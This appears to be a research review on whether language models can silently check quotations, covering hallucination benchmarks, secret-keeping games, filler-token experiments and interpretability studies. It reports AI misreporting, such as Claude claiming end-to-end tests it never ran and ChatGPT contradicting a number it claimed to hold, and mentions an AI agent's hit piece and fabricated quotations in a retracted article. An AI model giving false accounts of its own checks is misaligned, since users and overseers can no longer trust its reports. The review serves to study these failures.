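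The same problem has turned up in more realistic work. Anthropic's examples of how Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers include a case in which Claude claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, Claude concluded from a test it didn't run that it had found a security problem.

### Why a quotation is different

Fable 5 might check its report in hidden reasoning text, or it might do so silently. In either case, software has already done the hardest part by producing the result "1 failed", which the model only has to repeat accurately. The passage about the pier comes with no such result, so the model has to do the comparison itself, and if it does so silently, there is no record for anyone to inspect.

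A developer can make the two tasks more alike by giving the model a search tool:

1. The model writes a candidate quotation and sends it to the tool.
2. The tool searches the passage for those words and returns "1 match" or "0 matches".
3. The model returns the quotation if there was a match. Otherwise, it tries another or reports that it found none.

If the model submits the sentence with "lorries", the tool returns "0 matches", and the rejected draft stays in the log. It now makes sense to tell the model to audit its quotations, just as it makes sense to tell it to audit a progress report. The model could still ignore the result, so a developer who needs a guarantee also needs software to search the final answer.

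Anthropic recommends a block of instructions with a similar rule for agents that handle payments or customer records. Claude may say it did a check "only if a tool result in this session showed it before you acted". Otherwise, it has to name the person who told it about the check. It must also admit if it skipped a required check or got the result too late. A model following this rule could not report that it had silently compared three drafts with the passage. Anthropic cautions that the block guides Claude but "doesn't enforce anything", and advises having a person approve each call to any tool that can move money.

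Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, advises developers to have Claude show the command it ran and the output, since reading these is quicker than repeating the test. Developers can also have a fresh model try to refute the result, or install a "Stop hook", software that can prevent Claude from ending its turn. A hook is more reliable than a request in a prompt because the model can't skip it, though Claude Code overrides the hook after it has blocked Claude eight times in a row.

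### The retracted Ars Technica article

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a hit piece. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog. According to Techdirt, Shambaugh responded that they "were not written by me, never existed, and appear to be AI hallucinations themselves". Two days later, Ars Technica announced a retraction in an *Editor's Note* (2026), citing "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

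One of the two reporters, Benj Edwards, took full responsibility in a statement on Bluesky, much of which Harrison Dupré quotes in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards was working from bed with a fever and tried an "experimental Claude Code-based AI tool" to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for an outline. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He added that people had written the article's text.

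Accounts differ on why the first tool failed. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* attributes the failure to a content policy triggered by the mention of harassment in Shambaugh's post. Techdirt points out that Shambaugh's blog blocks AI crawlers.

In his statement, Edwards named the products he used and said he wanted exact words from the Claude-based tool. The false quotations seem to have come from ChatGPT, which he had consulted about an error and may never have asked for quotations. The statement doesn't include his prompts, so we can't know whether either prompt prohibited invented quotations or asked for a check, and the case can't count as a failure of a self-checking prompt.

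The incident shows how a paraphrase can become a quotation when text passes from one tool to another. A reader who finds a sentence in an outline of "verbatim source material" has no reason to suspect that it came from somewhere else. Searching Shambaugh's post for each quotation would have exposed the problem before publication, whichever tool caused it and whatever its instructions were.

Some users complain that a model invented a quotation after they told it not to. These complaints are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Without the full prompt, the source and the response, readers can't tell whether the source was in the context or whether the user's wording allowed a paraphrase. The complaints also can't show how often this happens, because people seldom post about quotations that turned out to be right. Still, a single well-documented case would show that the instruction doesn't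 always prevent invented quotations.

### How often current models guess

Figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis give some idea of how often a model guesses when it has no source. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and software. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined to answer.

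Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is much higher, at roughly 57% (12 out of 21), because that rate counts only the questions it did not answer correctly.

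| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | When tested or listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 92% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 51% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% (calculated from rounded scores) | Version 1.1, after October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | Version 1.1, after October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% | Version 1.1, after October 2026 |

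The GPT figures, from Artificial Analysis (2026), are not strictly comparable with the others because they predate version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Still, two leading models guessed on only about 4% of the questions they couldn't get right, while others guessed on more than half.

A model can get a low rate through caution alone, since one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which has far fewer parameters than usual, has one of the lowest rates on the list at 8%.

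Hallucination rates also depend on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the available models' performance. Both the original and revised rates are far below the 51% and 92% from Artificial Analysis, so the two organizations are evidently measuring different things.

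These rates can't predict how often a model will misquote a document in its context. AA-Omniscience gives the model nothing to copy from, and a wrong answer usually means the model didn't know the fact. Artificial Analysis' version of the legal test Harvey LAB is a closer match, because agents produce documents from a set of source files. Graders compare each document with those files, and a single material hallucination reduces its score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement.

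## Behavioural tests of drafts that are never written down

An experimenter can test indirectly for a draft that a model doesn't write out. If a model can hold three unwritten quotations while it compares them with a passage, it should also be able to hold something simpler, such as a number between one and ten. Several studies have asked models to choose a number or a word, keep it secret and answer questions about it. Other studies give a model extra tokens but no chance to write any reasoning, and measure whether it solves more problems.

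### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. They followed the instruction with a fixed reply in which the model supposedly confirmed that it had done so. In 200 separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, in another 200 whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. The study was first released in May 2025, so the models are old by current standards.

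Suppose a model picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 4 in the other 40%. It should then say yes to 7 in 60% of the conversations that ask about 7, say yes to 4 in 40% of those that ask about 4, and never say yes to any other number. These shares should add up to 100% whatever the model's preferences, because it picks exactly one number in each conversation. This assumes that the model answers honestly and that the question doesn't influence its choice.

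The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave these results:

| Number asked about | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers in 200 conversations | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

Dividing 217 by 200 gives a total share of 1.085. This is close to 1, but probably by coincidence. When the same model had to think of a number between 1 and 3, its total was 2.18, and with numbers up to 20 it was 0.08. Most other models were nowhere near 1 even with ten numbers:

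| Model | Total |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

(The remaining model, o1-mini, has a published total of −0.005, which must be a mistake, since probabilities can't add up to less than zero.)

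A total of 0 means that the model answered "no" for every number from 1 to 10. "No" is the more likely answer for any single number, and these models seem to have answered each question on that basis. A model that answered "yes" at random a tenth of the time would get a total of 1, so the small Llama model's 0.98 is weak evidence that it had chosen a number.

The fixed reply also limits what the test can show. The experimenters wrote it, so even the reasoning models couldn't write down a number before the question. Every conversation contained the same text up to that point, and chance enters only when software picks a token, so the activations were effectively the same too. If a model had settled on a number by then, it would have been the same number in every conversation.

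*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes this argument and adds a control. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. The models did report a choice reliably when it was written in their context. In the control, the context included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", and the models put about 99.9% of the answer probability on the stated choice. When Shkolnikov instead let a model pick an option at random and added its pick to the context, later answers matched the pick about 99% of the time.

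### Hangman

In November 2025, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman (*LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, 2026). According to its reasoning summary, Gemini chose GALAXY, and it displayed six blanks. When the researchers asked whether the word had an A, the next reasoning summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A.

The six blanks and the question fit both words, but the correct answer is "yes" for GALAXY and "no" for JUNGLE. If the first turn's reasoning text is gone, the model has the same context whichever word it chose, so it gives "yes" the same probability in both cases and can't be reliably right for both. Baldelli and colleagues prove more generally that, in games of this kind, a model with access only to the visible conversation can't guarantee consistent answers while more than one secret still fits that conversation. A model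 could avoid the problem by using the same word in every game, because it wouldn't need a record of its choice.

To measure consistency, Baldelli and colleagues had four open models host 50 games each and discarded their reasoning text between turns. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word. They tested five words that fitted the board, including the revealed one. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the other four.

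The models passed in only 2% to 12% of games, and they failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman. In a similar game, in which it played a patient with an undisclosed illness, it usually denied every illness suggested.

### Bulls and Cows

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, tested a consumer product on a game with stricter scoring. In Bulls and Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 has four digits in the right places, and 45987 has two correct digits in the wrong places.

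On 26 November 2026, the researchers played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice. A program tracked which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted all of ChatGPT's answers and always guessed one of them. In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have chosen a number and later contradicted itself. The first contradictions came at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6, respectively.

In the fourth game, ChatGPT's first six answers left only one possibility, 73685. The program guessed that number, so the only consistent response was that all five digits were right, but ChatGPT replied that two were. When the researchers gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT said in the fifth game that it had forgotten it. In each of the other four games, it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers, including all eight in the first game.

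A host that did have a number in mind could also contradict itself by making scoring mistakes, so contradictions alone are weak evidence that there was no number. Huang, Sun and colleagues found a clear example in a game about everyday objects. The model answered up to 250 questions, such as whether the secret object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, the share rose only to 27.5%.

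Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a number was picked beforehand. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never picks a number but answers each guess so that at least one number fits all its answers so far. The simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. Telling the two hosts apart would require a record made before the first guess.

The ChatGPT study is small, with one account, one language and one day of play, and the experimenter entered the scores by hand. But the transcripts are public, and the results fit those from the larger Hangman study.

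### Giving the model a private store

Baldelli and colleagues also tried giving the models a place to write, hidden from the user. In one version, they kept all earlier reasoning text in the context. In another, the model had a short note and could decide when to update it. In a third, the model rewrote the note in a separate step that software ran after every turn. A typical note held the secret word, the letters guessed and the lives remaining.

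| Hangman: games with consistent answers | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All reasoning text kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private note, updated when the model chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private note, updated every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The private note was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning text. Its contents mattered more than its length. Four existing memory systems scored no higher than 14% because they stored what was in the visible conversation. One of them recorded that the user "wants to guess letter 'h'" but not the word the user was trying to guess.

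Qwen3 32B did well when software made it update the note every turn, but hardly benefited when it could choose whether to. Even with a compulsory note, it passed the game about illnesses only 18% of the time, compared with 12% without it.

Models can also use reasoning text to hold information within a single turn. In another test by Huang, Sun and colleagues, models had to think of four numbers, set one aside and shuffle the rest through a long series of steps. If they followed the steps correctly, the last number left would match the one they had set aside. DeepSeek-V3 got a match in 4 of 150 attempts when it didn't write out its working and in 48 when it did. DeepSeek-R1, which writes reasoning text by default, got a match every time. The test again used fixed replies in place of the model's earlier turns, so R1 presumably made up its four numbers only at the end and then worked through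 the whole routine in writing.

For Bulls and Cows, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having software, instead of the model, pick the number, store it where the model can't read it and score each guess. Before the first guess, the software would also publish a hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets the player confirm afterwards that the number never changed. String matching similarly moves the comparison from the model to software.

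### Answering after filler tokens

A silent check needs to last only until the model has answered, so it doesn't require memory that persists between turns. Experiments with filler tokens are more relevant to such checks. In these experiments, the experimenter inserts text such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and the model must then answer immediately, without written reasoning.

In 2023, a team led by Tamera Lanham found no benefit to early models from replacing written reasoning with rows of full stops, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) likewise found no improvement in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on generated arithmetic problems. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model to show a measurable gain in his tests.

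Greenblatt's main test used 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them without filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. That is about 53 more problems, far too many to be due to chance. Meaningless Latin text worked equally well, and so did stating the problem five times. Written reasoning helped much more. With up to 12,000 tokens of it, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6%.

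The effect of filler varied widely between models. On the generated arithmetic problems, it raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the problem instead raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 68.3%, so that model evidently can benefit from some kinds of extra text. Greenblatt couldn't tell whether filler helps with anything except arithmetic, because even his word problems involve a lot of arithmetic.

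Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers, and some of them on counting variables in code. They report gains of up to 13 percentage points. This table shows the effect of counting from 1 to 100 on seven of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic: without filler | Arithmetic: with filler | Multiplication: without filler | Multiplication: with filler |
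|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The study lists an even larger gain for Claude Opus 4.6, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but most of it may not be real. Opus 4.6 often ignored the instruction to answer immediately and wrote out its reasoning, including in about 90% of responses with filler. The researchers discarded those responses, and the few that remained were probably for easier problems. With Opus 4.5 they could prevent this by starting the answer themselves, but the software for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow that.

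In one variation on the multiplication test, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points when the filler came after the question but only 1.6 when it came before. This makes sense, because a model can't work on a question it hasn't reached. In another variation, telling the model what the filler was for did not add to the gain. Accuracy was 80.7% when the prompt mentioned the filler and 80.8% when it didn't.

A long self-checking instruction also adds tokens. If it comes after the passage and the question, it could improve an answer in the same way as counting to 100, whatever its content. That is another reason to compare it with a plain request of the same length.

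Brauer and colleagues found the largest improvement on a task whose prompt contains all the necessary information. In one problem, *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and the model must find 3*da* − 79. It has to get from 51 to 81 and then to 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% on such problems, and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. A later version, Kimi K2.5, could produce the filler itself, and in the attempts where it did, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

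Extra tokens don't always add useful computation. They also change the positions of everything after them and can disrupt a model's behaviour. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 397B a list of animals as filler, its accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero because it stopped following the answer format.

### Why models can do one and not the other

A model can get from 51 to 164 without writing anything down because the equations determine every step. It can work out that *da* is 81 at any position after the question, and it will get the same result if it has to work it out again. But nothing in the instruction to think of a number makes 7 a better choice than 4, so the model needs chance to choose differently in different conversations. The results of chance are recorded only in the tokens that the software picks, so the model can't hold on to a number it has supposedly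 chosen but hasn't written down.

The secret-keeping tests therefore don't rule out a silent check within a single answer. Pell's sentence is in the harbour passage, so its wording, like the value of *da*, doesn't depend on an earlier choice that the model has to remember. A model could in principle find the sentence and compare it with what it is about to write before it produces the first word of the answer. Three silent drafts that differed by chance would be much more like the secret number, and these results make such drafts very unlikely.

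Better arithmetic with filler, however, doesn't show that a model drafted or checked anything, because it may simply calculate more accurately at the first attempt. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model might use filler to explore several candidate answers at once, but they have no direct evidence that it does. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have since decoded some of what the activations at filler tokens contain.

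One of their tests does resemble a silent check. Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" if the product met a certain condition, much as the composite prompt requires "No matching quotation" if every draft fails. When told to reply "N/A" if the product was odd, it correctly did so in 33.5% of cases without filler and 44.5% with it. But the last digits of the two numbers are enough to show whether their product is odd, so the model didn't need a candidate answer to check. When the condition was harder, that the product left a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it correctly replied "N/A" in only 8.7% of cases without filler and 10.0% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

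Opus 4.5 could multiply such numbers correctly most of the time, yet it rarely withheld an answer that met the harder condition. It may have been unable to work out the remainder silently. Or it may not have had a complete product to test, because it had to decide on "N/A" before writing the first digit, when it could still have been working out the later ones. Similarly, a model silently checking a quotation has to decide whether to give it before writing the first word.

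None of these experiments measured fabricated quotations. To measure them, an experimenter could turn reasoning text off, give a model a passage and a question, and add filler before half of the answers. If the model misquoted less with filler, the experimenter could keep the amount of filler fixed and vary the number of drafts requested, which would help distinguish checking from copying more accurately.

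## Measurements of what happens inside the model

If a model silently compares three quotations with a passage, its activations must at some point represent the quotations and the result of the comparison. Researchers with access to the network can look for these representations directly, but the activations are unlabeled numbers. DeepSeek V3, for example, produces about 7,000 of them per token at each of its 60 layers, according to Brauer and colleagues. Several methods help people interpret these numbers, and they support different conclusions.

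### Probes, concept vectors and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. They might collect a model's activations on thousands of quotations, label each quotation exact or altered, and train a probe on most of them. If the probe labels the rest correctly, the activations contain information about whether a quotation is exact, but the model may not use that information.

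A concept vector is a pattern of activations associated with an idea. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) built one for "dog" by recording a model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about dog" and subtracting the average activations for 50 unrelated words. Researchers can then measure how strongly the pattern appears while the model does something else. The vector may also carry unintended meanings.

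The logit lens applies the network's last step to activations from a middle layer, giving every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens often hint at what that layer represents.

None of these measurements shows that a pattern affects the output. To show that, researchers must intervene by adding the pattern, removing it, or copying activations from one run of the model into another. If the output changes as they predicted, the activations they changed can affect the output.

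An intervention can make a model do things it rarely does by itself. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added concept vectors for absent objects while models described photographs, the objects appeared in up to 87% of captions. This suggests a difficulty for silent drafting, though it doesn't show that models usually describe absent objects. A model with the draft answer "lorries" in its activations would have to keep it separate from what the passage contains.

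### Candidate rhyme words

The best evidence that a model can have several candidates in its activations comes from an experiment with rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined whether the model chose "rabbit" at the end of the second line or had prepared it earlier.

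Researchers built a more readable replacement for part of Claude's network, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the end of that phrase activated features for its rhyme, which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Both were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

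The researchers then intervened in the original model by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and adding a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the likely last word, but the same intervention at any other token had no effect. When they suppressed only "rabbit", Claude also changed the middle of the line, replacing the comparison with wording that led to "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the added word 70% of the time. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, Claude normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

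Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their examples show what can happen but not how often.

Later studies differ on how common this planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that interventions at the end of one line can change the next line's rhyme and the words leading up to it, in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The same method also worked on answers to questions. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models and found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all of them. But when they copied activations between runs, only Gemma 3 27B depended on that information, and the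 other models apparently didn't use it.

The results may be compatible. An added pattern can be stronger than any the model produces itself, so a small model might follow a planned word that researchers supply even if it rarely plans one on its own.

"Rabbit" and "habit" nearly meet one condition for a real check, because both were candidates before the model had settled on its answer. But each is a single word, with the rest of the line still unwritten, while a draft of Pell's sentence has about 27 tokens. There is also no sign that Claude tested the words and rejected one. The rhyme features activated words that already fitted, and the poem had no source to compare them with.

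The features may also represent meaning more than exact wording. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' successful examples, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare". A similar representation of Pell's sentence might not distinguish "vehicles" from "lorries".

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Other prompts told them not to think about the word. Lindsey measured how strongly the word's concept vector appeared at each token of the sentence, using other unrelated words as a baseline.

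All the models represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it less strongly, but usually still above the baseline. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation was strong at some tokens and weak at others, for no obvious reason. It faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the words the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present in the last layer.

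The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent when the prompt contained only a remark about the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". Promising the model a reward if it thought about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

An instruction can therefore change a model's activations without changing its text, as a silent check would require. But "aquariums" was already in the prompt, and the model only had to keep representing it, without producing a candidate or comparing anything. A self-checking prompt contains words such as "draft" and "compare", and a model might represent those words strongly while only copying Pell's sentence.

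In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Its activations contained patterns for "orange" and "fruits", and also for "thinking" and "imagery". A pattern for "checking" found in the same way might only reflect the instruction to check.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which the prompt didn't specify what the model should represent. The model had to output one fixed sentence 50 times, and it received a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt. A probe calculated the score from the model's activations, for example by measuring how positive the sentence seemed. The model was told only to maximize the score. Because the sentence stayed the same, the model could raise the score only by changing its activations. Some sessions rewarded positive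 activations, some rewarded negative ones, and others gave random scores.

The researchers tested four open models with three kinds of sentence. They made 120 comparisons between sessions with opposite rewards, using both the probe's output and the model's own description of the sentence. In 45 of these, the sessions ended significantly further apart in the rewarded direction. The effects were all small and varied greatly between models. In the middle layer, the probe's output for sentiment rose over the session even when the scores were random.

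Aoki and colleagues argue that earlier evidence of control may depend on cues in the prompt, and Lindsey's prompts do name the word. They add that a model could fail their test and still have the ability. A self-checking prompt openly describes the task, so a model would not need to discover a hidden target to follow it. This doesn't establish whether the model can carry out a comparison silently.

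### Silent arithmetic

In a better example of silent work, from Anthropic's study, Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the painting. Its activations contained a pattern for "nine" and, at later layers, one for "seven". Neither number was in the prompt or in the sentence Claude wrote, so the model had calculated both itself.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic used a method called the Jacobian lens to find activation patterns that tend to make the model produce particular tokens. The method estimates how a small change in activations affects the probability of each token, both immediately and later in the text. Averaging these estimates over 1,000 prompts gives one pattern for each token. Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space.

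After Claude was told to silently choose a sport, "soccer" was the top-ranked pattern in its J-space just before it answered, and replacing that pattern with "rugby" changed the answer to rugby. This is a fairly weak test, because the method looks for patterns that make a model produce particular words. The result is also consistent with the failures in the secret-number games, since the researchers read the pattern just before the answer, when Claude could have been choosing a sport for the first time.

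In a stronger test, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Neither animal's name is in the answer, so Claude must have used the new pattern in a further step.

Anthropic also removed the most active J-space patterns at every point in the text. Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but it could still extract facts from passages about as well as before. This fits the idea that a model can quote accurately through copying alone, though the evidence is only suggestive because extracting facts is a different task from quoting word for word.

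The J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at a time, so three drafts of Pell's sentence, at about 81 tokens, may not fit. However, a model might only need to represent which sentence to copy. The standard lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it could miss a complete quotation stored in another form.

Other patterns look more like the result of a check. When Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared in its J-space. When it failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid, "damn" and "failure" often appeared. Claude can evidently register some problems without writing about them. But someone else had written the code, and neither example shows Claude replacing a draft answer because of an error.

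### What the activations at filler tokens contain

Filler tokens, such as dots or counting, improve some models' arithmetic. Brauer and colleagues examined the activations of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 while the models processed these tokens. Some questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). On these questions, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly at early filler tokens and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

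The researchers also tested whether they could recover these values without already knowing them:

1. They applied the logit lens at every filler token in the second half of the network.
2. They subtracted the average result across all questions, which removed tokens that scored highly everywhere.
3. They added up the remaining scores and kept the top 50 tokens.
4. Another language model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, guessed which numbers or concepts were involved.

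With the better of two judging models, the intermediate values were among the top two guesses for 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, they were among the top two tokens 35% to 85% of the time. The judge relied partly on context, such as the names of elements. When the researchers removed everything except numbers, its success rate on DeepSeek's two-fact questions fell from 82.3% to 36.4%.

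To test whether these activations affected the answer, Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored activations at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

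These experiments are strong evidence that models can calculate over meaningless text and use the results. However, 74 is a step towards 80, not a candidate for the final answer. If a model were checking its sum, the activations might contain 80 early, then some sign of whether 80 was right, and sometimes a different sum. Brauer and colleagues don't report such a sequence.

When DeepSeek V3 solved simple systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with and without filler, but with filler they were spread across more tokens. This looks more like one calculation with extra room than several drafts. The comparison covers a single task, and the lens can't detect everything a network computes, so other silent processes remain possible.

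### Signals that an answer is right

Other studies look for signs inside the model of whether its answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that often reach an answer in their reasoning, write a word such as "wait", and try again. They split the reasoning at these words, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each intermediate answer with the correct one, and trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each attempt.

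For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, a probe scored a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time. A similar probe predicted whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt and 79% at its best. However, about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its best. The training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower overall accuracy, so the 84% figure is more informative.

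The signal seems to depend on the subject. The probe trained on MATH also worked well on grade-school maths, where it scored right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time. On logic puzzles, it did so only 63% of the time, not far above chance. A probe trained on maths might therefore reveal little about quotations.

The researchers next had software end the reasoning when the probe's confidence in an answer reached 85%. This cut token use by about 24% and barely changed accuracy (88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full reasoning). The model had often continued after its activations indicated that it had the right answer, and the extra text helped little. In a real check, the verdict must be able to change the answer, but here the software acted on the signal when the model did not. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model used the signal in some other way.

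### A pattern that leads to more written checking

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, compared activations immediately before a model writes "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, usually a full stop or closing bracket, where no such reconsideration followed within 100 tokens. The two groups differed clearly. They also differed in a base model that had no special training in reasoning and reconsidered its work in only 0.6% of its responses.

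Zhu and colleagues subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a "self-reflection vector". They strengthened or weakened this pattern while models solved problems from a 500-question version of MATH. For comparison, they also tried adding the word "wait" whenever a model was about to finish early:

| Model and intervention | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no change | 44.8% | 1,294 |
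| Qwen2.5 7B, "wait" added | 46.0% | 3,986 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, vector strengthened | 56.8% | 2,671 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, no change | 92.7% | 3,585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, "wait" added | 93.1% | 7,111 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, vector strengthened | 93.5% | 8,959 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, vector weakened | 91.2% | 2,439 |

Longer answers alone can't explain Qwen's improvement, because adding "wait" produced even longer answers and a much smaller gain. DeepSeek-R1, which already reconsidered its work in most answers, gained less than a point while writing more than twice as much. The effect also varied by subject. On a set of difficult science questions, strengthening the vector lowered Qwen's accuracy from 16.2% to 14.8%.

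The vector affects how readily a model starts to reconsider its work, but the model does the reconsidering in its written output. An instruction to check might raise the same tendency, which would help explain why such instructions can lead to more written checking. This effect would not explain how a model could check a quotation when it writes only the answer.

### Doubt and comparison

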